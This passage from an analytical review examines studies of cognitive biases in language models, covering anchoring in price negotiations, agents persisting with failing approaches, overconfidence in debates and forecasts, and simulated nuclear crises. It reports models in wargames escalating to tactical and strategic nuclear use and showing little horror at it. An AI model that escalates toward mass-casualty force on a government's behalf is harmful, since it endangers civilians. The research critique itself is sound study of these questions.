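The stock options make this a poor test of sunk costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dollar returns 90 cents in the failing division and $1.20 in the other, and that the options pay the executive 2 percent of what the failing division earns. Putting the whole budget in the failing division costs the company $15 million but earns the executive $900,000. A selfish executive would do this even without any bias. The leader close to defeat in Kahneman and Renshon's account has a similar conflict of interest.

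Barkett and colleagues compared the model's allocation of about 69 percent to the failing division only with an even split, and their prompt described a leader confronting sunk costs. A better comparison would keep the options and the family troubles but say that the executive joined last month and that the company had never funded either division. If the model still gave the failing division about as much, past investment could not be the reason.

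At least a quarter of the trials ended at 64.61 percent, and at least another quarter ended at 83.60 percent, the highest answer in any trial. These are strange proportions for a model to choose so often, and they could reflect an error in how the researchers extracted the answers.

Overall, o4-mini showed no human-like escalation in the version closest to Staw's experiment, and its two dramatic results have other plausible explanations. This broadly agrees with the paired-prompt tests. Malberg and colleagues measured a small escalation effect in GPT-4o, and Kraishan measured a small effect in the opposite direction, though that direction is uncertain.

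### Anchoring in price negotiations

The evidence for anchoring is stronger. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Kyoto University had models bargain over 161 items from a dataset of online classified ads. A seller and a buyer each received a target price and exchanged up to 20 messages. In the baseline condition, neither received instructions about tactics. In the anchoring condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In a third condition, they also told the buyer that the seller was doing this. Each model bargained over every item twice in each condition, with randomly assigned personalities, which did not correlate significantly with anchoring.

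Takenami and colleagues scored the deals with a utility formula. Their scores can be converted to a simpler scale, where 0 percent is the buyer's target price and 100 percent is the seller's. On that scale, the average deal fell at these points.

| Buyer | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
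| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 50% | 67% | 49% |

The first four models bargained against copies of themselves, while o1 faced a GPT-4o seller and QwQ faced a Qwen2.5 seller. The high opening offer raised the price for every buyer. Warning the buyer reduced the increase but did not come close to removing it for the four models that answer directly.

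After each deal, the buyers answered a 16-item questionnaire designed to measure people's satisfaction with a negotiation. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers were slightly more satisfied when they had paid more, though some of the differences were not significant. GPT-4o's average rating of the negotiating process, for example, rose from 5.30 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale. Takenami and colleagues suggest that talking a seller down from a high opening price feels like a success, and they note that people's satisfaction can also diverge from their financial result.

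Anchoring may not explain all of the increase. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. The baseline seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the anchoring seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening offer rose by only $200 but the final price rose by $300, because the anchoring seller also conceded less. The instruction may have made sellers tougher throughout, and a buyer can pay more to a tougher seller without misjudging anything. A cleaner test would script the seller's later concessions and change only its first offer.

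Other bargaining experiments also have trouble separating anchoring from other explanations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that opening offers on payment strongly predicted the final payment when buyers went first. But buyers with different private information opened with different offers, and they would probably have ended with different contracts even without anchoring. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found lower prices when the buyer made the first offer, which could be due to anchoring or to some other advantage of moving first.

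In the Kyoto study, the anchored side gave way instead of refusing to settle. A government that used such a model as its negotiator might therefore accept bad terms rather than go to war for better ones. Anchoring would block a deal only if a model anchored on its own side's extreme demand, or if both sides learned to open with demands so high that they could not close the gap in time. The researchers tested neither possibility.

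### Does reasoning reduce anchoring?

Takenami and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. QwQ's results fit this conclusion well, but o1's fit only in part. The high opening offer raised QwQ's price by 17 points, compared with 28 for Qwen2.5, the model its developers built it from. When warned about the tactic, QwQ paid no more than in the baseline. Without a warning, o1's price rose by 28 points, slightly more than GPT-4o's 26. With a warning, it rose by 14, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

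Kraishan, by contrast, found that anchoring in his paired prompts was just as strong when models reasoned most. One likely explanation for the difference is that a buyer in a negotiation can compare each offer with a target price. Questions like the advertising budget in Kraishan's scenarios have no correct answer, so further reasoning may only produce better arguments for a figure near the anchor.

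Bose's anchoring test supports this explanation. It uses an index that is 0 when the anchor has no influence and 1 when the answer moves as far as the anchor does. Gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented goods, while people typically score about 0.49. Bose points out that using the anchor may be rational for an invented quantity, since the prompt offers no other information. A government estimating its chance of victory has some relevant evidence but no known answer, so its situation falls between these two cases. Bose did not test questions of that kind.

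The two studies also measured different things. A negotiated price depends on bargaining skill as well as judgment, and the reasoning models paid less as buyers than their counterparts even in the baseline. The high opening price could have distorted QwQ's estimate of a fair price, and QwQ could still have got a good deal by insisting on its target. Differences between QwQ and Qwen2.5 could also come from other effects of QwQ's extra training, while Kraishan switched reasoning on and off within the same model in two of his four model families.

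The amount of reasoning may also affect anchoring. Takenami and colleagues set o1 to its highest level of effort, whereas GPT-5.1 reasoned only briefly in Kraishan's experiment. But DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen reasoning model averaged well over a thousand tokens in Kraishan's experiment and still anchored, so brief reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

A third study falls between the two. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked eleven models 100 questions. For 60 of them, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the model first had to answer whether the correct figure was higher or lower than a given number, and then estimate it. The other 40 opened with an unrelated number, such as the one a slot machine stopped on. DeepSeek-R1 showed a clear anchoring effect on 25 percent of the questions and a Qwen3 reasoning model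 on 22 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for GPT-4o and 60.5 percent for the smallest model tested.

Huang, Bie and colleagues regard reasoning as the best remedy they tried, but only a partial one. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 differ by only about two questions in a hundred, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on the unrelated numbers (15 percent against GPT-4o's 12.8). Most of the improvement in their results comes from using large models instead of very small ones.

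Newer reasoning models can still be sensitive to the order in which they receive evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a search tool and asked them about fictional people and events. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer 45.5 percentage points more often when the document supporting it came first than when the one supporting the right answer did. For Claude Opus 5, the difference was 26 points. When the models received all the evidence in the prompt, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

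Agents had only three actions, so an agent that used one to search and two to read the relevant documents had seen one source for each answer. Favoring the first source is an arbitrary way to break that tie, but it does not require misjudging strong evidence. An intelligence agency searching under time pressure could face the same problem and give too much weight to the first report it receives.

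### Agents that persist with a failing approach

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites tests in which programming agents repeated failed actions and reread files as their sessions grew longer. This resembles escalation of commitment, but an agent can repeat itself for reasons unrelated to the effort it has already put in.

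Xiao and Yu ran the best-controlled experiment on this question. They gave agents puzzles such as finding the organization founded by the curator of a fictional event. One chain of documents led from the curator to the answer, and another led through the event's organizing committee to a dead end. Before some trials, they filled the agent's record with ten searches along the dead-end chain, and before others, with ten irrelevant searches of about the same total length. They then checked whether the agent ever switched to the productive chain.

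The dead-end record reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. In seven of them, switching fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points but stayed above 80 percent of trials. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant searches and 23.5 percent after the dead end. Because the two records were the same length, length alone cannot explain the difference.

In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described identical earlier work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. The description made no detectable difference in any model. If agents persisted because they needed to justify their own choices, they should have abandoned another assistant's work more readily. The result is consistent with the o4-mini trials, where the model favored its own investment no more than a predecessor's.

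The remaining possibility is that earlier effort, whoever made it, makes an agent persist, but simpler explanations could also account for the result. After the dead-end searches, the prompt instructed the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off, so an agent following that instruction would stay on the same path. The record also contained many names from the dead end, which a model could easily reuse in its next search.

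*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found direct evidence of something like this in small models. When a tool call (an instruction that an agent sends to another program) failed, keeping it in the record made every model tested more likely to write the same call again, even though the record also contained the error message. The paper's explanation involves language models' tendency to copy text they have just seen, and it leaves open whether the effect occurs in the largest models.

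Training can also determine how persistent an agent is. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained at different horizons, or lengths of task. Longer horizons helped agents recover from setbacks, but the same persistence hurt them on tasks that needed little work. On one simple task, an agent trained at a horizon of 8K succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 steps on average, while one trained at 16K succeeded in three of eight and took 23. In some of its failures, the 16K agent broke a working program while correcting a minor formatting problem. Eight attempts per agent are too few to establish the difference on that task.

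All of these observations come from experiments and benchmarks, not from agents in everyday use. Researchers could use logs of deployed agents to measure how often the agents persist, but to learn why, they would have to vary how much an agent had already spent while keeping its prospects the same.

### Deadlock between negotiating agents

Deadlock in a negotiation is equally ambiguous evidence of sunk-cost bias. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two models bargained on behalf of an autonomous vehicle and a human-driven one. In one example, the experimenters gave both models aggressive roles, and after five rounds they still had no workable agreement, although both had adjusted their bids. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) describes simulated negotiations among regulators and financial firms in which the parties were still making incompatible demands at the deadline. Neither example shows that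 sunk costs caused the deadlock, and in the first, the assigned roles could explain it.

Sometimes failing to agree is the correct result. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, deliberately includes cases in which no deal would satisfy both sides, and an agent does well by walking away. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but had trouble finding efficient and fair deals.

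The first section's example of sunk costs, in which A and B have already fought for a year, could provide a proper test. An experimenter could tell one group of agents that each side has spent nothing so far and another group that each has spent 30, and give both groups the same odds and future costs. Agents that ignore sunk costs would make the same demands in both groups. If the second group demanded more and reached fewer deals, the experimenter would know that past spending was the cause.

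## Overconfidence when models compete with each other

The biases in the last three sections change how a language model values an outcome or responds to a number it has just read. Overconfidence can distort the estimate of who would win, which comes first in the bargaining model. Researchers use "overconfidence" for several different errors, some of which matter more in a dispute than others.

A model can be overconfident about facts, by overestimating the chance that its answers are correct, or about its ability, by expecting to complete tasks that it then fails. It can also overestimate its chance of beating a rival, which is close to what psychologists call overplacement. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) defines overplacement as an inaccurate belief about how one compares with others. The players in the 2006 war game made this error when they predicted their rank.

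Mutual optimism depends only on each side's estimate of its chance of beating the other, so errors about facts and ability can cancel out. If A and B both overrate the accuracy of A's missiles but agree on the odds, they can still settle. The same is true if each army overrates its own ability to take a fortified town and overrates the other's just as much. The two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent only when at least one side overrates its strength relative to the other.

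Language models are often overconfident about facts, but this is weak evidence about war. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on reasoning problems with known answers. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. People about as accurate as the better models were far less overconfident.

### Calibration

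A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. A model that assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 50 answers is calibrated at that level if 40 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 30 are.

Many studies report a single figure, the expected calibration error. The researcher groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose the same model gives another 50 answers at 60 percent confidence and gets 35 of them right, so it is underconfident by 10 points on those. Its calibration error is the average of 20 and 10 points, or 0.15, although its average confidence of 70 percent is only 5 points above its accuracy of 65 percent. The error measures how far off a model's probabilities are, but not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

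### Debates between language models

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of models' overconfidence about beating a rival. Between February and May 2025, Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should share one carbon market. They ran 60 debates in each of four versions of the experiment.

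Both models wrote their opening speeches at the same time, then their rebuttals, then their closing speeches. In the later rounds, each could read all the earlier speeches but not the one its opponent was writing. After every speech, each model estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning. Its opponent could see the number only in the last version.

| Opponent and information | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% |
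|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the odds given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with both sides' estimates visible | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

These estimates are too high regardless of who won. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so calibrated debaters' estimates would average 50 percent across both sides, however unequal their skills. This conclusion doesn't depend on the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried, which were unreliable: they reached a unanimous verdict in only 38 percent of debates and gave 72 percent of the wins to the side opposing the motion.

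Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a greater than 75 percent chance of winning. The two estimates can't both be right, but a little disagreement would be reasonable in any single debate, because each model had just written a closing speech and had not seen its opponent's. The averages are stronger evidence of overconfidence because private information cannot explain them.

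Nine of the ten models became more confident when they debated other models. Gemma 3 27B's confidence rose the most, from 67.5 to 88.3 percent. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose confidence fell from 65.4 to 64.0 percent. Its average opening estimate was also below 50 percent in all three versions against a copy of itself. The three models built for reasoning (o3-mini, QwQ and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) had the highest opening estimates against other models. This ranking did not hold in every version, and Prasad and Nguyen found no correlation between overconfidence and type of model.

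Individual models also varied around the seemingly perfect average of 50.0 in the third version. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36 percent and Qwen-Max at 43, while the other eight models averaged between 52 and 53.

Prasad and Nguyen cite a study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 percent on average, close to the models' opening estimate against copies of themselves. But the debaters' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with 8 for models that faced different opponents. The debaters evidently thought some debates were nearly hopeless and others nearly won, whereas the models expected to win almost every time. The comparison is loose, because the students may have known more about their opponents.

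### What these estimates would do to bargaining

In the first section's model, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent plus the total cost of war as a percentage of the prize. The table applies this condition to the averages from the debates, treating each average as both sides' estimate of their chance of winning a war.

| Source of the estimate | Each side's estimate | War must cost more than this share of the prize for a deal to exist |
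|---|---|---|
| Different models, opening | 72.9% | 46% |
| Different models, closing | 83.3% | 67% |
| Copies given odds of 50%, closing | 57.1% | 14% |
| College debaters | 65.0% | 30% |

At the total cost in the first section's example, 20 percent of the prize, only the copies that had received the correct odds could reach a deal, and only barely, because each would demand about 47 percent of the prize. The college debaters would also fight, so the models' overconfidence could cause a war even if it were no worse than people's.

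The increase in confidence during the debate may matter more than the starting level. Suppose the two sides' combined losses from a war would equal half the value of the prize. They could still agree on a division at their opening estimates, but not after three rounds of arguing their own cases. Diplomacy that consisted mainly of argument might therefore make a settlement between such models less likely.

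The fourth version of the debate bears on Fey and Ramsay's argument that a rational side learns from its opponent's willingness to fight. Each model could see that an identical copy of itself was confident of winning, but its own confidence still rose by almost 11 points, about as much as when the estimates were private. This resembles Slantchev and Tarar's leader, whose unfounded confidence does not respond to the other side's confidence. Bluffing probably explains little of the result. Some models wrote that they were setting their visible estimates strategically, but visible estimates were no higher on average than private ones.

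### From debates to wars

Prasad and Nguyen assigned each model a side to argue. Their rebuttal template included a passage headed "Why We Win", which the model had to write before it estimated its chances. The estimates may have risen partly because the model had just argued that it would win. Governments do something similar when they ask a general staff to plan an offensive and then ask whether it would succeed, so the result could still apply to war. It may not apply to a model that a government consults as an outsider.

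The wording of the question also leaves some doubt about whether the models' answers are probabilities. Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of the number as a dollar bet. A stake is not the same as a probability, because someone who is 60 percent sure of winning a bet at even odds, and who cares only about average winnings, should stake everything. Still, the models seem to have treated the number as a probability. When the prompt gave odds of exactly 50 percent, o3-mini answered 50 in all twelve of its opening estimates.

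The models also never had to act on their estimates. A model that gave an estimate of 83 percent might still have accepted half the prize if offered it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) examined how estimates relate to decisions by offering models contracts to write short programs. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Each model received nine contracts in a row. For each one, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined, and it learned the result if it had accepted.

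Each model accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above a certain level and declined them when it was below. That level was higher than the 50 percent at which a contract breaks even, so the models acted more cautiously than their estimates implied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, the correct rate, although its stated confidence fell much less. GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many contracts and made almost no profit.

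Similar caution could make a settlement possible. Suppose both sides put their chances of winning at 73 percent but bargain as if they were 58 percent. If the costs of fighting are 20 percent of the prize, they could reach a deal, because the two 58s add up to 116 percent, and the excess of 16 is smaller than those costs. However, most of the models became less cautious once they had lost more than $2, which Barkan and colleagues compare to a weak form of prospect theory. A model losing a war might be less willing to settle for the same reason.

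These contracts do not prove that the stated number caused the decision. The model gave both in a single line, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written. The prompt also told it to decline any contract it was not confident about, which could account for the caution.

Giving the models the true odds eliminated their average overconfidence at the start and reduced their overconfidence at the end from 25 points to 7. The models may have copied the number from the prompt without correcting any judgment, but a copied estimate would still make a deal possible. However, nobody can tell two governments their exact odds in a war. It is also unclear how reliable this remedy is, because Prasad and Nguyen's main text implies that the models with visible estimates did not receive the 50 percent figure, while the prompt in their appendix includes it. If the appendix is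 correct, those models opened at 63.5 percent despite being given the odds.

Another remedy, which can be used without knowing the odds, is to ask models to consider explicitly why their opponent could win. When Prasad and Nguyen did this, confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67.0 to 70.1 percent. This slowed the increase, but if both sides were that confident, a deal would still exist only if war cost more than 40 percent of the prize. The next section covers nuclear crisis games, in which the stakes are closer to those of a war and models assess themselves as well as their rivals.

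### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A state that relied on AI agents for part of a military or cyber operation would want to know whether the agents could complete that part. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a computer can check the result.

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. They then gave ten models 499 longer tasks repairing existing software and asked for a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models.

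Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. A second copy of the model doing the repair estimated the chance of success at several points during the work, and a fresh copy then judged the finished repair.

| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Estimate after the repair | Actual success rate |
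|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell as work on the repair went on, whereas it had risen during the debates. Claude Opus 4.5 even became underconfident. But the drop was not very informative, because confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the repair eventually worked. Confidence was high again once the judge could see a complete, plausible-looking repair.

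Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the task about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy. This difference may explain why Claude models grew more confident in one experiment and less confident in the other, although the tasks and the versions of Claude also differed. If it does, a government might get more cautious estimates from an agent that had no part in the operation.

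Asking the judge to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so it became less confident without getting better at telling them apart. Lower confidence alone is little use for choosing which repairs to trust, but it would still help in bargaining, because mutual optimism depends on how high the two sides' estimates are.

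A model can overrate its own work without overrating it relative to a rival's. Kaddour and colleagues also had models judge repairs from other companies' models, and the judges were overconfident in every combination. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than other models' repairs, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. In a contest, GPT's bias toward its own work would produce mutual optimism if the other side had a similar bias, whereas Gemini's bias toward its rival's work would reduce it.

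More recent models make the same kind of error. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict from a task's description alone whether they could complete it on a computer's command line. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

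Difficulty may explain some of these gaps. Models failed most of the repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, so a model that always put its chance of success at 50 percent would have looked overconfident by 15 to 28 points. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, as people are. This problem does not affect the debates, because the average chance of winning is always 50 percent.

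### Calibration on geopolitical questions

Forecasting an international event differs from both of these situations because the model usually has no stake in the outcome. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four models on events from the first half of 2025, including 25 questions on geopolitics. On the geopolitics questions, GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.09 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.12. After the models read up to ten news excerpts about each question, the errors rose to 0.16 and 0.21.

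This looks like good calibration that news reports made worse, but 25 questions are too few to be sure. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily score 0.09 by chance. GPT-5's Brier score, the measure of accuracy that Friedman used for officials, improved slightly with the news, from 0.14 to 0.13.

Some of the scores are also impossible. GPT-4.1 was right on 88 percent of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34, which a model would get by being certain of every wrong answer and only 50 percent sure of every right one. The error probably arose because the prompt asked for a yes or no and a confidence level, while the formula takes the probability of a yes. A no given with 90 percent confidence should be entered as 0.1, not 0.9.

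The same confusion probably affects the most striking figure in a larger test. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. GPT-5.2 had by far the largest calibration error, 0.395, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning made calibration worse. But the numbers GPT-5.2 gave as probabilities of a yes were above 50 percent for 299 of the questions. If it had predicted yes that often, it would have been right about 40 percent of the time, but it was right 65 percent of the time, so it must often have given its confidence in a no.

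Simply comparing each model's average confidence with its accuracy avoids this problem. Average confidence ranged from 74 to 82 percent across the five models, while accuracy ranged from 64 to 69 percent. All five were overconfident, but by much less than the models in the debates. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by less than 5 points, GPT-5.2 by about 15 and Qwen3-235B by 16. Only six of the questions were about world affairs, although many others were about politics and elections.

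Models can overpredict violence in some countries and underpredict it in others. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two older models whether deaths from armed conflict would rise sharply over a 30-day period in each of 22 countries. For the seven countries whose conflicts receive the least coverage in English, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases, but only 53 occurred. For the four with the most coverage, GPT-4o did not predict a rise in any of the 120 cases, and five occurred. The models had only the country's name and the dates, and they answered yes or no, so this was not a test of calibration. The results suggest that a model may treat some countries as permanently violent and others as permanently stable.

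Models may also respond too little to new evidence. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a test by Yuan and colleagues in which models typically revised their forecasts inconsistently and too cautiously. This could prolong a war, because battles are one of the few ways an overconfident side might learn its real chances.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

More capable models are not consistently less overconfident. In Barkan and colleagues' short programming tasks, overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. On the contracts, Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the less capable Sonnet models. More reasoning may not help either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident while their accuracy fell.

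AI forecasting has improved much more clearly. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and machine forecasts, suggested that AI systems were as accurate as superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters.

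These results leave little room for severe overconfidence. If a forecaster gives a 90 percent probability to events that happen 65 percent of the time, the 25-point error adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the Brier score. Nel puts superforecasters' typical scores at 0.15 to 0.20, so a system with errors that large on most questions could match superforecasters only if it were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that the agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

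Two governments that consulted the same impartial forecaster would have no mutual optimism, since its estimates of their chances of winning would add up to 100 percent. But each government would be asking a conditional question, namely whether it would win if they fought. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse at conditional questions than the best people.

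## Language models in simulated international crises

In a crisis simulation, a language model plays a government or advises one, and researchers record how far it escalates. In several of these studies, models were quick to threaten or use force, including nuclear weapons. This aggression does not show that the models were biased, because a bias is a departure from a standard, and escalating may be the correct way to play the game.

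In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) used a game in which a model can be aggressive without being biased. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none. Launching destroys Beta, wins the game and carries no risk of retaliation. Most people would be far more worried about a model that launches than one that holds back, even though launching is not an error by the game's standard and holding back may forfeit a victory.

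Escalation in a simulation has at least four possible explanations. The model may share a human bias, such as a tendency to take more risks when losing. The prompt may have given it a goal, such as winning, that force helps achieve. The model may be imitating war stories and strategic texts from its training data. Or escalation may be the best move under the rules. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the rules are responsible, for example, a model should stop escalating once the rules no longer reward it, whereas a biased model should continue.

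### The first wargames

In the best-known early game, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared players simulated by models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated players could be more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

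In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they asked it to write privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76. The model's aggression therefore depended heavily on the prompt, although it may just have been following instructions when it de-escalated.

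Making the model's word choices less random also lowered the score, to 3.33. This suggests that nearly half of the original escalation came from unlikely choices the model made by chance rather than from a systematic preference. The scoring magnified the effect of such choices, because the most peaceful actions earned −2 points and a nuclear attack earned 60.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides, Alpha and Beta, were nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Seven scenarios supplied the reason for the crisis, such as a test of an alliance, a race for minerals or a threat to the regime.

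On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 steps. Payne gave each step a number that the models did not see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, and all-out conventional war was 100. The first use of a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850, and strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

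At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. Strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the simulation raised a lower choice to the top of the escalation ladder. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short article about the study, Payne (2026) adds that the models expressed little horror at the prospect of such a war, although he had reminded them how devastating it would be.

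But the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps, and a side won outright when its lead reached 5 points. Threats to destroy cities gained little territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities did not count toward the result.

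One side's gain was always the other's loss, so as far as winning was concerned, the game had no bargaining range, meaning no division of the territory that would leave both sides better off than fighting. The games can therefore show how models fight, but not whether a bias would make them miss a settlement that both sides should prefer.

### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 won more often and used tactical nuclear weapons more often when games had a deadline. In the open-ended games, it lost all four times it faced another model and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games. In the games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game.

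GPT-5.2 was too restrained in the open-ended games, judged by the standard of winning, which is the opposite of a hawkish bias. Payne suspects that finetuning on human ratings taught it to avoid escalation unless the alternative was certain defeat. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

The scenario, rather than the deadline, may have changed GPT-5.2's behavior, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Under the prompt for one scenario, each leader's success required "decisive nuclear action" before the rival was ready. Under the prompt for another, leaders had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He also mentions earlier rounds of the first scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when the simulation did not enforce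 the deadline. That comparison would be more informative, but he gives no figures.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a known ending in a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks alone, next best if neither attacks, worse if both do, and worst if only the other attacks. Every game could last up to ten periods. Conflict broke out in 65 percent of the 80 games in which the agents did not know this limit and in all 80 games in which they did.

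This behavior is consistent with a response to incentives. Agents have no reason to hold back in the tenth period, because there is no later cooperation to protect. An agent that expects an attack in the tenth period should therefore attack in the ninth, and so on back to the start. Many agents gave this argument in their private reasoning, though they did not follow it strictly. When they knew which period was the last, peace lasted 1.7 periods on average. If the same reasoning drove GPT-5.2, its sudden aggression under a deadline was not a cognitive bias.

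### Misjudging the rival

The forecasts in Payne's study are better evidence about bias, because he could compare each one with what the rival did. The table gives the results in points on his ladder.

| Model | Average size of error | Average direction of error | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |
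| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |

Payne describes GPT-5.2's errors as wishful thinking, like that of leaders before the First World War. But Gemini tended to err in the opposite direction, and Claude didn't tend to err in either direction, so the three models have no common bias. Payne also reports that every model had an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points when it underestimated its rival, but this figure averages only the predictions that were too low, so it would be positive for any forecaster that sometimes guessed too low.

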